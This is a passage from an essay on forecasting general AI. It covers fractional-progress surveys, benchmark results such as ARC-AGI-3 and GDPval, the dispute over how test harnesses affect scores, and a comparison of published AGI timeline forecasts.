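Nobody has measured this ratio, and the factor of ten is only an illustration. In this example, raising the ratio from two to ten changes the forecast more than raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100. Forecasters who already use computation as their unit should probably choose a smaller ratio, because growth in computation accounts for much of what today's systems can do, and they would otherwise count that growth twice.

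## What completion would mean for general AI

Davidson's formula estimates when somebody will build a general AI. That would be a working artefact, which is only one of the five finishing conditions. The slow argument's figure of a century comes from sciences that finished by settling a theory. AI researchers might build the machine, settle the theory, do both, or do neither.

| Outcome | What it would mean | Closest historical case |
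|---|---|---|
| General AI and a settled theory of intelligence | Developers can calculate what a system will be able to do before they build it | The nuclear reactor |
| General AI without a theory | The system works, but nobody can explain why | The steam engine before Carnot |
| A theory without general AI | Researchers know what intelligence requires but cannot build it | Fusion power |
| Neither | Many useful systems, with failures that nobody can fully explain | High-temperature superconductors |

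By most definitions, AI research at the end of 2026 has produced neither a theory of intelligence nor a general AI. A field can have a theory without the machine. Physicists worked out in the late 1930s how stars fuse hydrogen, and nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. A theory of intelligence might show that a general AI needs more computation than anyone can afford. If a company builds a general AI that nobody can explain, its engineers will have met their goal, but Winston's hope for a computational theory of human intelligence will still be unfulfilled.

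### Whether general AI has to wait for a theory

Some people argue that general AI must be far off because AI has no mature theory. Written out, the argument runs:

1. AI researchers have no settled theory of intelligence.
2. Nobody can build a general AI without one.
3. Researchers will need decades to settle one.

*Conclusion:* general AI is decades away.

McCarthy held a version of this view. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, cites a 1977 article in which McCarthy said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first.

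AI has no settled theory of intelligence, though researchers have settled parts of the subject. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson recalls that when he presented a paper on probability at the main AI conference in 1991, someone asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. By 2012 the mathematics of probability was standard in the field. But developers have no theory for predicting which abilities a large network will gain from a given course of training.

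Inventors don't always need a theory first, since steam engines and aeroplanes both worked before anyone could properly explain them. But those examples were chosen from successes, and some inventors failed because they lacked a theory. Alchemists, for example, never made any gold, so they had nothing to improve by trial and error. AI developers are closer to the builders of early engines and gliders, because they already have systems that do useful work and tests that show which changes help.

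There is also little evidence that a theory is decades away. The ten sciences in the table of settled theories took a median of 49.5 years, counted from an early discovery that historians identified afterwards. But nobody knows whether someone has already made the equivalent discovery about intelligence. A working machine might also give theorists something to study, as steam engines did for Carnot.

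A better defence of the argument is that, even if a theory isn't necessary, progress without one may stall at any time, and nobody can predict when. Research on high-temperature superconductors stalled in this way. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) lists several things a theory of AI might settle. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, improves a model at other work. Nobody anywhere knows whether general intelligence needs some ability that current methods cannot easily produce.

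But a field without a theory is also bad at predicting its own obstacles. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents did not work and would need another decade. Others thought agents would first need a way to keep learning after training, or some other large change in design. Two months later Karpathy was describing agents as a powerful "alien tool". As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had made no progress on the supposed obstacles and had only trained larger models for longer. Wiblin also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working in the US government, who wrote in March 2026 that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, and that people were "flying blind". The lack of a theory is therefore a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but not to favour late ones.

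### Forecasting from the distance covered

One way to forecast without a theory is to ask experts how far their field has come. If researchers covered a share *f* of the distance to human level in *T* years, and they keep the same pace, the time remaining is

*T*/*f* − *T*.

In 2012 Hanson estimated that work on probability in AI had gone 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in the previous twenty years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, leaving 180 to 380. Other researchers at the same conference roughly agreed, and over the next five years he asked experts in other subfields the same question whenever he met them. He asked about each subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight one can always define an area around whatever went well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the answers. The table gives some of them, with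 the remaining years that the formula implies.

| Subfield | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Past human level before the period began | 0 |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
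| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The formula is very sensitive to small shares. Cardie and Kautz differed by only ten percentage points on language, but their answers differ by a century.

A larger survey in 2016 asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, regardless of how long they had worked in their subfield. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the formula to both surveys, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

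| Group | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, about 15 people | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all 107 usable answers | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |

The formula gives 372 years for someone who answered 5% in 2012. This is a total of 400 years, minus the 20 already worked and the 8 between 2012 and 2020.

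Experience accounts for much of the difference between the surveys, because Hanson questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. The subfields also differed, as Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named. AI Impacts gives two possible reasons why veterans' answers imply longer waits. Newcomers may overrate recent progress, or progress may have sped up, so newcomers saw only the fast part. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said their subfield was accelerating.

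Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in one decade and 10% in the next. A researcher who worked through both decades would report 15% in twenty years, and at that average pace the rest would take 113 more years. A colleague who arrived for the second decade would report 10 of the remaining 95 points in ten years, which implies 85 more years. If the pace kept doubling every decade, the rest would actually take about 24 years. Acceleration can therefore make both estimates far too long, but at this rate it explains only a small part of the survey's gap between 142 and 24 years.

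Most of Hanson's early respondents had noticed no acceleration, but this is weaker evidence of a steady pace than it seems. To notice that the pace had doubled from one decade to the next, a researcher who thinks a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years would have to distinguish 1.7% progress in the first decade from 3.3% in the second.

Critics have objected that the long estimate, 372 years, also implies an absurd amount of computation. A straight-line forecast assumes that past conditions continue, and in the twenty years before 2012 those conditions included roughly thousandfold growth in the number of transistors on a chip. If computation kept doubling every two years from GPT-3's level, developers would match Cotra's estimate of the computation performed by all of evolution after about 116 years, with more than 250 years still to go. Physical limits would stop this growth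 much sooner, but then the conditions behind the forecast would no longer hold. Someone who thinks that ideas were always scarcer than computation can resist this objection, although the record since 2012 makes that view harder to believe.

The surveys also suggest that people do not mean anything very exact by a fraction of the way. Answers from respondents who described their subfield as machine learning in general imply 32 years, while answers from those in narrow areas imply 44. Yet machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its parts do.

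### How the estimates have fared

The long estimates have been inaccurate for language. At Cardie's rate, programs would reach human level in about 2093, and at Kautz's in about 2196. AI systems matched people on SuperGLUE, a set of hard language problems, in January 2021. SuperGLUE does not cover the whole subfield, but broader tests show similar results. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations, set by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. According to Wiblin, the best models produced better answers than professionals on about 40% of the tasks in September 2025, and by July 2026 graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI systems did the later grading, and human judges might have been less generous.

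AI systems do much worse when they have to run something for weeks. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. Models now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The company Andon Labs also put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail under human managers too. Wiblin says models have gone from catastrophic failure to "mere failure" at such work, and that nobody can yet measure whether the gap between tidy and messy tasks is closing.

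Hanson's estimate of several centuries could still be right about general AI, but only if the remaining abilities are far harder than language turned out to be. The 2016 survey's date of 2056 is thirty years away, so it has not been tested. It matches the year the same researchers gave when asked directly when there would be an even chance of human-level AI. The match is reassuring only if they worked out the two answers separately, and other ways of asking about the date gave less consistent results.

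AI companies still use the same kind of estimate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in the first half of 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on general AI, as quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). If AI covered 75% of the distance in the 70 years since 1956, the formula gives 23 more years, but counting from 2012 gives fewer than five. Brockman himself expected general AI within a couple of years. The percentage means little without a starting point and a definition of 100%.

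### The receding finish line

Early AI researchers often wrote about general AI as a single problem that they would soon solve. Simon said in 1957 that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind within a "visible future". Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

People who retell these forecasts often exaggerate them, as Muehlhauser found when he read the originals. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but on the same page he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed the most extreme prediction to Minsky, a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists,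 about 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. More than half therefore expected it by 2022, but the largest group, who expected it after that, have not been wrong so far.

The optimists also misjudged what would count as evidence. Some believed that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. Programmers eventually beat the world champion with methods that were of little use for anything else, and people stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Supporters of AI complain that critics change the standard every time a program meets it.

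*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, defends changing the test for general AI after a program passes it, because some problems reveal their full size only as people solve parts of them. Engineers could not learn how driverless cars would cope with emergency crews until the cars drove well enough to encounter them on the road. Nobody seems to have foreseen that protesters would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on them, or that one car would drive into wet concrete. Cancer researchers similarly learned from their first drugs that cancer is many diseases. On this view, if a program can play chess without general intelligence, chess was the wrong test.

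The argument implies that *D*, the amount of work a problem requires, appears to grow as people work on it. Suppose the known work would take ten years, and every year of work reveals another six months of it. The total would be 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years. If every year of work revealed another full year, the field would never finish. This could also help explain why veterans report that a smaller share of the work is done, since they have seen more new work appear.

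The essay's forecast shows the limits of the idea, because a problem can keep growing for years and still be finite. The essay predicted that general AI would take decades, partly because language models could then do only short tasks that needed no background knowledge or revision. Models can now finish some tasks that take a person a week, although they still do badly at open-ended work like running the café. Driverless cars, which the essay described as not ready, now carry paying passengers in several cities.

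Changing the criteria for success after a test is reasonable when the test was only a substitute for the goal, but people who do it after every result can never be proved wrong. They can avoid this by saying before a test what passing it would show.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, had done this before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on it in September 2026. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

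ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, which differ because of the harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and retains. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and, between moves, keeps only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to also keep the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compress long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7% with this second harness at the lowest reasoning setting, so what information the model could retain mattered more than how long it reasoned.

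Many people compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the new model's 62.7% on the same harness. That is still a very large improvement in a short time.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the question. The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies. There is a good case for using the other score to compare AI with people, because a person does not forget their train of thought between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, said in August that general features open to every customer were fair but a harness built for the benchmark was off limits. OpenAI's features seem to meet that condition.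 But ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra is still some way from doing that.

The foundation did not call Astra an AGI, even after the higher score. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. The makers thought that a general AI would have to pass the test, but that other systems might pass it too. They had also expected AI to need many more moves than people, but Astra used fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels.

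Others were less cautious. After the launch, Brockman said of general AI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. When Huang made the same claim earlier in the year, he meant a much easier target, an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia.

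### Current forecasts and what they forecast

Published forecasts of general AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because they predict different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives its authors' dates for an "Automated Coder".

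| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes a text-only Turing test, does well on a school maths exam and a test of ambiguous sentences, and learns an old video game | September 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | An AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) |
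| Metaculus, general AI | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test with probing judges, answers expert questions, writes programs and can assemble a model car | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | A system on sale that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

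Much the same users made both Metaculus forecasts in October 2026, so the three-year gap between them mostly reflects the different definitions. Each of the two strictest definitions is harder than the other in some respects. The Metaculus definition requires some skill with a robot, which the Forecasting Research Institute's does not, but a system could pass all of the Metaculus tests and still be a poor lawyer or manager.

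The institute's panel estimated when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does. The dates assume that this agreement comes before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the 50% chance by 2050 by that 80% gives an overall chance of about 40%, which reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine median answers to two questions, which may not be consistent with each other.

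Forecasts differ even when everyone is given the same definition. The institute also asked when an AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts may have been too cautious. They expected that at the end of 2026, the longest task an AI could complete this reliably would be one that takes an expert 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours in May.

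Forecasts also change quickly when the definition stays the same. In late October 2025, Metaculus users expected the stricter kind of general AI in June 2033, and a year later they expected it more than two and a half years sooner. For the weaker kind, the subject of Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), their forecast had moved from 2027 to June 2028 by June 2026, then returned to 2027 that autumn. Changes this large within a few months suggest that the forecasts are sensitive to recent news.

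The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than its Automated Coder. In a later update, the project moved its dates only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The project says all its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption already looks doubtful, since OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

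Their simplest calculation is a modern version of Hanson's method. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in roughly the middle of 2028.

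Measuring the distance in doublings makes the exact finish line much less important. If an Automated Coder had to make programmers 32 times as fast, the wait would grow by only four months. The starting point matters more, since the wait would be 44 months if today's speed-up were 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible figure. The estimate also depends on the gain continuing to double, and much of the evidence for that comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity.

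Extrapolating the length of coding tasks and the revenue of AI companies gave similar dates. The researchers find this agreement somewhat encouraging, but the same few people chose the main assumptions for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), states that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. General intelligence in a machine is presumably one of these capabilities, since human brains show that physical systems can have it. People can easily mistake this conditional claim for a forecast.

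The conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or people might do research forever without developing it. Bostrom argued that the order in which people pursue technologies affects when they get them, but probably not which ones they eventually get.

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify how long this takes, so someone who expects general AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 3000 can both accept it. Davidson's formula also implies eventual success without fixing a date, because its chance of success approaches 100% over time, whatever the first-trial probability.
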